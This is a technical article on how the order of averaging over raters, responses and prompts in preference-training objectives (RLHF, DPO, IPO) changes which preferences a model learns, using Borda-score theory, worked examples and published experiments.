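# The Order of Averaging in AI Alignment Objectives

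## The averages inside a preference-training objective

Preference training is a stage in a language model's development in which people compare the model's responses and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it more often writes the kind they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use preference training for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of detail. People disagree about these qualities, but the result is usually one model for everybody, so the process has to combine many judgments into one. It does this mostly by averaging over the people who judged, the responses they saw, and the prompts that users typed.

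These averages are part of the training objective, the formula the algorithm tries to maximize. The same formula often contains steps that do more than add or scale numbers. For example, an S-shaped curve turns values into probabilities, a vote turns 51% into a win, and a minimum keeps only the worst score. Averaging before such a step can give a different model than averaging after it, and sometimes the two models have opposite preferences. The order of averaging is therefore part of how the objective combines preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions (formulas that measure how badly a model fits its data) as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without asking whether they are good rules.

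### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 40 contractors. Preference training is now one part of a longer process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

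The pipeline starts with raters, the people who compare or score model responses. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has some value r, and that the choice depends only on the difference between the two values, the reward gap Δ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The function σ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, and this shape causes most of the problems with averages.

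Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. They choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the log loss:

loss = − mean over comparisons of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. It also has no variable for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula implicitly assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism.

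Finally, an algorithm trains the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy should earn a high score without straying far from the reference policy π₀, the model as it was before preference training:

maximise, over π: mean over prompts of [ mean over responses from π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the mean of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to produce responses that score well but that people don't like.

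For a policy that can assign any probability to any response, this problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds because the bracket in the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the policy being optimized and the policy in the formula. Only the divergence depends on the policy being optimized, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are the same. With just two responses and a uniform reference policy, the solution reduces to π(A) = σ(Δ/β).

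Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward gap between two responses then equals β times the difference between their values of log(π/π₀), because Z(x) cancels. DPO substitutes that expression for the reward gap in the log loss, which lets it fit the policy to the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Where the averages are

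The pipeline takes an average in at least six places, and each has a nonlinear step somewhere beside it.

| Average over | What it combines | Nonlinear step beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | different people's preferences between the same two responses | the logistic curve; a majority vote, where developers merge votes before training |
| Opposing responses | one response's results against everything it met | the logistic curve, or another transformation of the chance of winning |
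| Tokens | the word-pieces of one response | division by the response's length; in some reward models, the logistic curve |
| Sampled responses | several responses to one prompt | division by the spread of their scores, as in GRPO (group relative policy optimization) |
| Criteria | separate scores for, say, helpfulness and safety | a minimum, a threshold, or a rescaling of each score |
| Prompts | everything that users ask | division by the number of comparisons per prompt; a limit on average harm |

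The average over opposing responses is the least obvious of these. Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives that apply a transformation Ψ to the probability of a response beating each opponent, then average the results over opponents drawn from the reference policy. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the mean chance of winning, called a Borda score in voting theory. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO target. The choice of Ψ can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose the first beats two opponents with probabilities 0.99 and 0.30, and the second beats each of them with probability 0.70. The second has the higher mean probability, 0.70 against 0.645, but the first has the higher mean log-odds, 1.87 against 0.85, because log-odds magnify the difference between 0.70 and 0.99.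 These probabilities can arise when raters disagree, but not from a single set of Bradley–Terry values.

Division also belongs in the table, although it looks less consequential than a vote. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. They averaged within each prompt before averaging over prompts. Had they pooled all comparisons with equal weight, a prompt with nine responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four. They averaged within prompts first because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all comparisons together, but the choice also affects whose prompts count more.

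Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and put each model's scores on a common scale before averaging them. If they had averaged first, a model whose scores ranged widely would have dominated the mean.

### Jensen's inequality

For a single rater the logistic curve is harmless, since a response with a higher value always has a better chance of winning. The curve starts to matter when an average comes before or after it. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference. On a curve that flattens as it rises, the height at the average point is at least the average of the heights:

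f(mean of X) ≥ mean of f(X), for a concave function f

For a curve that steepens as it rises, the inequality reverses. The two sides are equal when X is constant or when the curve is a straight line over the range of X.

Some reward models for mathematics give every token a raw score and use these scores to estimate whether the whole solution is correct. Lambert notes that one version averages the raw scores and then applies the logistic function σ once, which does not give the average of the per-token probabilities. For two tokens with raw scores of 0 and 6, averaging the scores first gives σ(3) = 0.95, while averaging the probabilities gives the mean of 0.50 and 0.998, or about 0.75.

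Both of those scores lie on the half of the logistic curve that flattens. Below zero the curve steepens instead, so when raters have gaps on both sides of zero, Jensen's inequality alone does not settle the direction. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use an approximation that covers this case:

mean of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(mean Δ) + ½ · σ″(mean Δ) · variance of Δ

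The factor σ″ measures how the curve bends. It is negative above zero and positive below zero, so disagreement among raters pulls the vote away from the side that the mean gap favours, and past 50% if the disagreement is large enough.

### Two rater types and two responses

A rater type is a group of raters who share the same values. Suppose response B presents its content in a table. Most raters find this slightly handier, but a minority use screen readers that cannot parse the table.

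| Rater type | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Reward gap Δ | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Minority | 20% | 6 | 0 | +6 | 0.998 |
| Mean | | 2.8 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.415 |

The order of averaging changes the winner, even with the same people and the same values. Averaging the gaps first gives +0.4, which the logistic curve turns into σ(0.4) = 0.599, so A wins. Applying the curve to each gap and then averaging gives 0.8 · σ(−1) + 0.2 · σ(6) = 0.415, so B wins.

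This difference affects the trained model. A reward model fitted to the votes learns a gap of log(0.415/0.585), or −0.345, whereas the gap in average reward is +0.4. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy trained on average reward writes A 59.9% of the time, and the policy trained on votes does so 41.5% of the time. A weaker penalty makes the two policies differ more, and at β = 0.1 the figures would be 98% and 3%.

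The approximation that Shirali and colleagues use predicts this reversal. The gaps have a variance of 7.84, and the formula gives 0.413, against an exact value of 0.415. The approximation is meant for small spreads, so this match is closer than one should expect. The reversal depends on large gaps. If every value in the example is divided by ten, the gaps stay on the nearly straight middle of the curve, the two orders give 0.510 and 0.509, and A wins under both.

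*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the mean of its raters' individual choice probabilities. It shows that the share of votes in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of this mean, with a variance of p(1 − p)/m for m votes. In the example, the share has a standard deviation of about 0.16 with ten votes and about 0.016 with a thousand. As the sample grows, the share converges to 0.415 rather than 0.599, which is a different quantity.

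Shirali and colleagues argue for average reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of raters' values (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of values that fits the preference data, and they see no good general reason to weigh people unequally. They also grant that the choice is social and political, not purely technical. A critic could question the 6 in the example, which is inferred from how reliably the minority chooses A and rests on the assumption that a point of value means the same for both types. If the minority were just more careful raters, the 6 would overstate how much they care, and the case for A would weaken.

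### Steps that commute with averaging

Not every average raises this problem. The log loss bends with the reward gap, but it is a straight line in the vote. Write v = 1 for a vote for A and v = 0 for a vote for B, and let q be the probability that the reward model gives to A. The loss on one vote is

−v · log q − (1 − v) · log(1 − q)

Suppose ten raters each vote once and four choose A. The ten losses add up to −4 log q − 6 log(1 − q). Replacing the ten votes with the share v = 0.4 gives a loss of −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q), a tenth of the sum. Both are smallest at q = 0.4, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.405. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) therefore writes the loss in terms of the pooled probability, without individual raters. Christiano and colleagues relied on the same property to handle ties, counting a rater who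 found two clips equally good as half a vote for each.

If some pairs receive ten votes and others only one, the vote share of each ten-vote pair must keep a weight of ten. Otherwise, pairs with many votes lose influence on a reward model that must fit all pairs at once.

A small change to the formula can remove this property. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the recorded choices is not the same as maximising their average log-probability. With four votes in ten for A, the average probability is 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is largest at q = 0. Without the logarithm, the reward model would therefore give A a probability of zero, just as it would if every vote had gone to B.

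Two successive averages also commute, provided that nothing nonlinear comes between them and the weights stay fixed. If developers knew every rater's values, they could average over raters to get each response's average reward, then average those rewards over the responses the policy generates. They would get the same result by computing each rater's expected reward under the policy and then averaging over raters.

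The average over prompts is a special case because in theory it has no effect on the best policy, as Shirali and colleagues remark. The best distribution of responses to one prompt does not depend on any other prompt. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving its responses to one can worsen its responses to another, and then the weight given to each prompt matters.

### What it means to ignore a preference

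A training method *ignores* a preference, or a failure of the model, if that preference or failure can change, within limits, without changing the trained model. Training on votes does not ignore the minority in the example, even though the minority loses the vote. If the minority's share grew from 20% to 25%, A's share of the votes would rise from 0.415 to 0.451, and the trained model would write A more often.

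The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the votes. Raising the value they give to A from 6 to 60 moves A's share of the votes from 0.4147 to 0.4152, because the logistic curve is already almost flat. A different population, in which every rater has the same gap of −0.345, produces votes in the same proportions as the original one, and therefore the same reward model and policy. Yet average reward favours B in this population and A in the original one. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses and two rater types, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous votes alone.

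Data from real raters leave the same ambiguity. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all comparisons were alike, that figure would fit two populations equally well: one in which everyone prefers the same response by a gap of 1.63 and chooses with some noise, and one in which 84% of raters always choose one response and 16% always choose the other. The order of averaging makes no difference when raters are identical, but with two fixed camps it may decide the outcome, depending on how strongly each camp feels, which the votes do not record.

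Averaging the values first instead ignores how the raters are divided. Four in five raters oppose A, but the policy trained on average reward depends only on the mean gap of +0.4, so it would be the same if every rater preferred A by 0.4.

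## Pooling many raters' votes into one reward model

To average raters' values before applying the logistic curve, a developer would have to know those values. Usually the developer has only anonymous votes and uses the log loss to fit one score per response to all of them together. With two responses, the fitted gap reproduces the vote share exactly, so the reward model in the running example ranks B first, with a learned gap of −0.345, although A has the higher average reward.

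With three or more responses, no set of scores may reproduce every vote share, in which case the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, which are their win rates averaged over opponents. An and Du treat this as the most notable case of developers applying a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

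### The Borda theorem

The Borda score is named after an election rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them on a ballot. Each point is a win in a pairwise comparison, so ranking candidates by their total points across voters gives the same order as ranking them by their average win rate.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, the fitted score of response a is higher than that of response b exactly when a has the higher Borda score.

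The proof starts from the loss on one pair:

−p(a, c) · log σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) − (1 − p(a, c)) · log σ(r̂(c) − r̂(a))

If r̂(a) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these rates must sum to zero for each response:

sum over c of σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c)

The reward model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but it can be wrong about wins against a particular opponent. If we add to both the predicted and actual totals an imaginary match of each response against itself, counted as half a win, every response faces the same list of opponents. The predicted total is then the same increasing function of score for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

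If every rater prefers the same response, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the scores always lowers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this. The penalty adds another increasing term to the left side, so the argument still holds.

One of their examples shows how far the fit can depart from the votes. Raters compare three responses, C, D and E, and always choose the one they value more. C has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. D has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom value C at 0. Everyone values E at 2. Solving the equations above gives scores of 1.17 for D, 1.03 for C and 0 for E.

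| Pair | Actual win rate of the first | Win rate the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| C against E | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| D against E | 0.90 | 0.76 |

C has by far the highest average reward (6, against 2.8 for D), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet the reward model ranks D first, because D's win rates add up to 1.3 and C's to 1.2. It therefore predicts that D would beat C, although 60% of raters prefer C. So a reward model trained on pooled votes can differ from both majority preference and average reward, even when those two agree.

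*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the fit as a projection. Minimizing the loss selects the win rates closest to the actual ones in KL divergence, among those that some set of scores could produce. The projection leaves the win rates unchanged if all raters share one set of Bradley–Terry values, but usually changes them if there are several rater types, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues prove.

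Anonymous pairwise votes also limit which voting rules a developer could use instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points by position in each rater's ranking, Borda is the only one that depends on win rates alone. For example, a rule that gives one point for first place and nothing otherwise depends on each rater's favourite among all the responses, which can't be determined from win rates.

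They checked the theorem in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater values a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the raters value a response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. Average reward therefore rises steadily up to 1, whereas the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The fitted scores followed the Borda score closely. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO, whose ratio π/π₀ ranks responses in the same way. They also extend it to pairs drawn from any distribution, provided the Borda score weights each opponent by how often it appears.

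### How the votes lose intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda score as an average over raters. If a rater always picks the response they value more, their contribution to a response's score is the fraction of sampled responses they rank below it. This fraction can't exceed 1, and it is the same for a rater's favourite whether they value it slightly more than the rest or far more. Average reward uses the rater's value for the response instead of this fraction.

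The flat end of the logistic curve has the same effect for raters who choose with some noise. So in the running example, raising the minority's gap from 6 to 60 hardly changes the votes, although it would raise the gap in average reward from 0.4 to 11.2.

The slope of the curve measures how much a slight change in a rater's feelings moves the vote. It is 0.197 at the majority's gap of −1 and 0.0025 at the minority's gap of 6, so the same slight change moves the vote about 80 times as much in a majority rater as in a minority rater. The vote is most sensitive to changes in raters who are close to indifferent.

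Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the company trains on their votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for students who need the money. If the company had instead collected numerical scores and fitted a model to them by least squares, the model would have learned the average reward and favoured the grant information. But such scores help only if raters use the scale in roughly the same way.

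The flattening is also useful, because a curve with a ceiling limits how much a small group can gain by caring intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores, which would at least show developers where raters disagree.

Losing intensity does no damage when raters' deviations from each response's average value are independent draws from a single well-behaved distribution, because the Borda ranking and the average-reward ranking then agree. Deviations caused by ordinary carelessness might meet this condition. Those of the screen-reader users in the running example do not, because they come from a feature of the responses. These users value A at 3.2 above its average and B at 2.4 below its average.

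### Which responses the raters compared

A response's Borda score is its average win rate against other responses, so it depends on which opponents are included. If all raters share the same Bradley–Terry values, the choice of opponents doesn't affect the ranking, because a better response has a higher win rate against every opponent. When rater types differ, the choice of opponents can determine which response ranks higher.

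Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common rater types and three responses, here called F, G and H:

| Response | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| G | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 4 |

G beats F by the narrowest of margins, 50.2% to 49.8%. Against H, however, F wins 57.5% of the votes and G only 52.0%. So G leads if raters seldom see H, and F leads if they see it often. Suppose that F and G appear equally often and that H makes up a share h of the sampled responses. F's lead in Borda score is then

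0.0545 · h − 0.0021 · (1 − h)

This is zero at h = 0.037. Raising H's share from 0.02 to 0.04 therefore moves the top rank from G to F, although no rater has changed their mind and G has the higher average reward throughout. The leads at those two shares are only about 0.001 and 0.0002, so a real dataset would hardly distinguish either from a tie. With equal shares for all three responses, F leads by 0.017. Collecting more votes can't correct this, because more votes only bring the estimate closer to a Borda score that depends on h.

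H is nobody's favourite, yet whether F or G wins depends on whether H is included. Voting theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a version where both types value H at only 2, F beats G under equal shares, with Borda scores of 0.62 and 0.55, but G would win if H were removed.

The ranking also depends on how careful the raters are. If choice sharpness s falls from 1 to 0.5, a rater with gap Δ chooses according to σ(0.5 · Δ), and G overtakes F when all three responses have equal shares. Noisier raters stay on the straighter part of the sigmoid curve, so the votes reflect more of type 2's strong preference for G.

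To see how often sampling could matter with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and grouped respondents by party leaning. The surveys record choices rather than values, so the researchers inferred a group's value for an option from the logarithm of the share of the group that picked it. Then, starting from equal sampling of the options, they searched for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the Borda ranking.

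Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 (9%) the top option could change. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough to change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues call this modest, but for a question with four options it comes close to dropping one of them. The search also let an option's share fall to one in 100,000. The test therefore shows that these 306 rankings could change under some sampling, but not how often ordinary sampling would change them.

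Another weakness of the inferred values is that the method counts disagreement within a party as noise. If half of a party's supporters pick one option and half pick another, it treats every supporter as indifferent between the two, so the test may have missed some sensitive questions. The Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions, and Shirali and colleagues suggest that this is because the parties often gave similar answers.

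### Compromises that nobody strongly favours

Their analysis of one Pew question shows that the Borda score can also favor an option that no group ranks first. Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Shifting 20% of the sampling weight was enough to change the Borda winner.

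A smaller example from Shirali and colleagues shows how a middling option can win. Three equally common rater types judge summaries of different lengths:

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. Against a short summary, two of the three types choose medium with probability 0.73, and the type that wants short summaries chooses it with probability 0.05. The mean is 0.503, and by symmetry it is the same against a long summary. Medium scores highest because, in each comparison, two types' slight preference for it outweighs the third type's strong preference against it.

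Because medium leads by only 50.3% to 49.7%, it gains little unless the KL penalty is weak. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a policy trained on these votes writes medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a policy trained on average reward. At β = 0.01, the shares are 64% and practically zero. The result also depends on the third type of rater. If only the other two types voted, medium would get 39% of the votes against either alternative and would come last.

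Whether medium is the wrong answer is debatable. A policy that writes short summaries half the time and long ones the other half gives the first two types an expected value of 2 each and the third type 0, while medium gives every type 1. Someone who cared most about the worst-off type would choose medium. Medium also has the highest Borda score, but that score is based on counting wins and gives no special weight to the worst-off type.

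Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, found a similar compromise with only two simulated raters. On a temperature scale from −10 to 10, one rater likes iced coffee, with a narrow peak at −2.5, and the other likes hot coffee, with a broader peak at 2.5. They cast 40% and 60% of the votes, respectively, on random pairs of temperatures, and the data do not record who cast each vote. A model trained on these votes learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

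In this case, the middle temperatures score well even though no third rater prefers them, because both raters dislike many of the other temperatures. If the raters chose without noise, the Borda score would be 0.70 at the first rater's favourite temperature, 0.75 halfway between the two favourites, and 0.80 at the second rater's favourite. Outside that range it falls off for both raters. The reward model therefore gives low scores to very cold and very hot coffee but similar scores to the temperatures in between, where the raters' strong opposite preferences largely cancel out in the votes and look like indifference. As a result, the policy spreads its probability across those temperatures.

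Dumoulin and colleagues compare this with a different order of averaging. In their model, a rater chooses between two coffees with probabilities proportional to a preference curve, which is e raised to the value the rater gives each coffee. When they averaged the two raters' curves before generating votes, as if one person liked both kinds of coffee, a model trained on the votes recovered both peaks. When they instead applied the choice rule to each rater and then averaged the probabilities, the trained model recovered neither peak.

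Averaging the raters' values themselves would give a third result. The best single temperature would be −2.07, almost the iced-coffee drinker's favourite, because that rater's value falls 16 times as steeply away from the peak. This is also a compromise, but it leans heavily towards the rater with the stronger feelings.

The same pattern appeared in text. Dumoulin and colleagues used two language models as raters, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50. For each of about 33,000 pairs of sentences, a coin toss decided which rater voted. A third model trained on the votes wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater did. When the votes came instead from a single simulated rater whose distribution was the average of the two, the trained model wrote both short and long sentences. The raters were artificial and as far apart as the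 experimenters could make them, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in a language model but not how common it is.

### Transforming win rates before averaging over opponents

The Borda score averages win rates as they are, but an objective can also apply a transformation Ψ to each win rate first, as the opening section described. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put this choice into a general objective:

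maximise, over π: mean of Ψ(p(y, y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution of opponents, μ. The function Ψ can be any function that never decreases as the win rate rises. The best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with the averaged result of Ψ in place of the reward:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( (1/β) · mean over y′ from μ of Ψ(p(y, y′)) )

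Suppose first that Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If one set of Bradley–Terry values generated the votes, the log-odds of each win rate equal the reward gap r(y) − r(y′). Averaging this gap over opponents y′ gives r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every response. The constant cancels, and the formula becomes the RLHF solution.

If Ψ leaves the win rate unchanged, the exponent is the Borda score divided by β. Azar and colleagues call this method identity preference optimization (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as ordinary RLHF whose reward is a response's average win rate against the reference policy. Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its loss for one vote, in which w is the chosen response and l the rejected one:

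( log[ π(w) · π₀(l) / (π(l) · π₀(w)) ] − 1/(2β) )²

IPO fits the difference in log(π/π₀) between two responses by squared error, and each vote sets a target of 1/(2β) in favour of the response it chose. Squared error is smallest at the mean of the targets, so the fitted difference is (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the first response's win rate. In the running example with β = 1, this is −0.085, compared with −0.345 under DPO. IPO's policy writes A 47.9% of the time, and DPO's does so 41.5% of the time.

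Much of that difference is one of scale. For close votes the log-odds gap is about four times the IPO gap, so IPO with a quarter of the penalty strength would give about the same result. Rescaling doesn't remove the difference when votes are lopsided. If every rater prefers A, the IPO gap is 0.5/β, and at β = 1 the policy writes A 62% of the time. The log-odds of a unanimous vote are infinite, so DPO drives the probability of B towards zero however strong the KL penalty is. Unanimous votes are common in practice because many pairs get only one vote, which makes their recorded win rate 0 or 1.

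Azar and colleagues proposed IPO largely for this reason. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in their small synthetic tests DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid it. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss restrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still drift away from the reference policy together.

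IPO ranks responses by Borda score and DPO by average log-odds only under their idealised objectives. In the opening section's example, one response has win rates of 0.99 and 0.30 against two opponents, and another has 0.70 against both. Average log-odds favour the first response, while the average win rate favours the second. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits those win rates, so DPO can only match each response's total wins. If raters are evenly split between the two responses and all pairs are equally common, DPO ranks the second response higher, as IPO does. When rater types disagree, the two methods therefore produce the same ranking if they use the same opponents, but differ in how far they push the policy.

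IPO also depends on the comparison set. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that IPO's formula represents the opponents' distribution μ and the reference policy π₀ separately, so researchers can study the effect of each. Developers often draw opponents from the model as it was before preference training, so a response's score depends partly on what that model tended to write. If the old model wrote many responses like H, the new one learns to favor F over G.

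No choice of Ψ can recover the strength of raters' preferences from their votes, because Ψ acts on win rates, which are already averages over raters. In the running example, Ψ's only inputs are 0.415 for A, 0.585 for B, and 0.5 for a response against itself. Any Ψ that increases with the win rate ranks B first, whether the minority's gap is 6 or 60. To rank by average reward, a method needs information about which votes came from the same rater or rater type.

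## Merging several votes into one label before training

The Borda theorem describes a reward model that learns from every vote, but many developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and process them before training. They may keep every vote as a separate example, replace the votes with the share that went to each response, record only the majority's choice, or drop the pairs on which raters disagreed.

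Keeping every vote and using vote shares are both linear in the votes. They lead to the same reward model, provided that each share keeps a weight equal to its number of votes. This holds for the log loss, as the opening section showed, and also for squared error. If v is a single vote, v̄ the vote share and q the probability that the model predicts, then

mean of (v − q)² = (v̄ − q)² + v̄ · (1 − v̄)

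The last term doesn't depend on q, so it doesn't affect training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies squared error to vote shares to reproduce the split among raters rather than find one true preference behind it. Majority labels and agreement filters are nonlinear and change what the reward model learns.

### Majorities and filters in the running example

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like A and B, each with votes from three randomly drawn raters. Each vote favours A with probability p = 0.415. The majority favours A when two or three of the votes do, which has probability

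3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ = 0.373

If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the share of labels that favour A is p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³), or 0.262.

| Treatment of three votes | Linear in the votes? | Share of labels for A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | yes | 0.415 | −0.345 |
| Train on the vote share | yes | 0.415 | −0.345 |
| Take the majority | no | 0.373 | −0.518 |
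| Drop pairs without unanimity | no | 0.262 | −1.034 |

As before, the trained policy writes A as often as the labels favour it when β = 1. The filter triples the learned gap, and in general a demand for m unanimous votes multiplies the log-odds by m. For this pair, that has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty strength by m. The filter also throws away 73% of the pairs. (Panels with a fixed mix of rater types behave differently, which one loss in the next section exploits.)

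Larger panels make majority labels more one-sided. The share of labels favouring A falls to 0.343 with five votes per label, 0.280 with eleven and about 0.04 with 101. In the limit, every label favours B, so the data no longer reflect the minority's votes. The minority could then grow from 20% to 31% of raters without changing any label, but at 32% every label would switch to A. The share of individual votes for A would instead rise gradually as the minority grew.

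With only two responses, majority labels exaggerate a lead but can't reverse it. With three or more, they can change the ranking, because the Borda theorem applies to whatever labels the model receives. In the earlier example with responses C, D and E, using all the votes ranks D first, because its win rates add up to 1.3 and C's add up to 1.2. Taking the majority of five votes raises C's win rates from 60% to 68% and D's win rate over E from 90% to 99%. The totals become 1.37 for C and 1.31 for D, so C ranks first. C has the highest average reward, so majority labels improve the result in this case.

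Published accounts differ on which treatment is standard. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls majority labels the usual choice. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) shows that the losses in several well-known projects amount to training on vote shares. Those projects first reduce graded answers to a win, a loss or a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does the same with MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, so "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one vote. Even a method that treats votes linearly can therefore follow a step that discards the strength of each preference.

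Filtering out samples on which raters disagree is also common. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, another public dataset, left out samples with high disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters reached no consensus.

### Tests of the four treatments

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on every vote, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

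| Result | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual votes | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Mean probability given to the favoured response when raters agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ability to detect divided pairs (0.5 is chance) | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.482 | 0.489 |

Majority labels made the models more confident, as the formula predicts, without reducing their accuracy. Neither treatment produced a model whose reward gaps showed which pairs divided the raters, partly because a small gap can mean either that the raters disagreed or that they were generally indifferent. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response detected divided pairs better, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2.

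Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of treating ratings by their effect on the trained policy. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, with about three raters per response. They used DPO to train seven small models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Another language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

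| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
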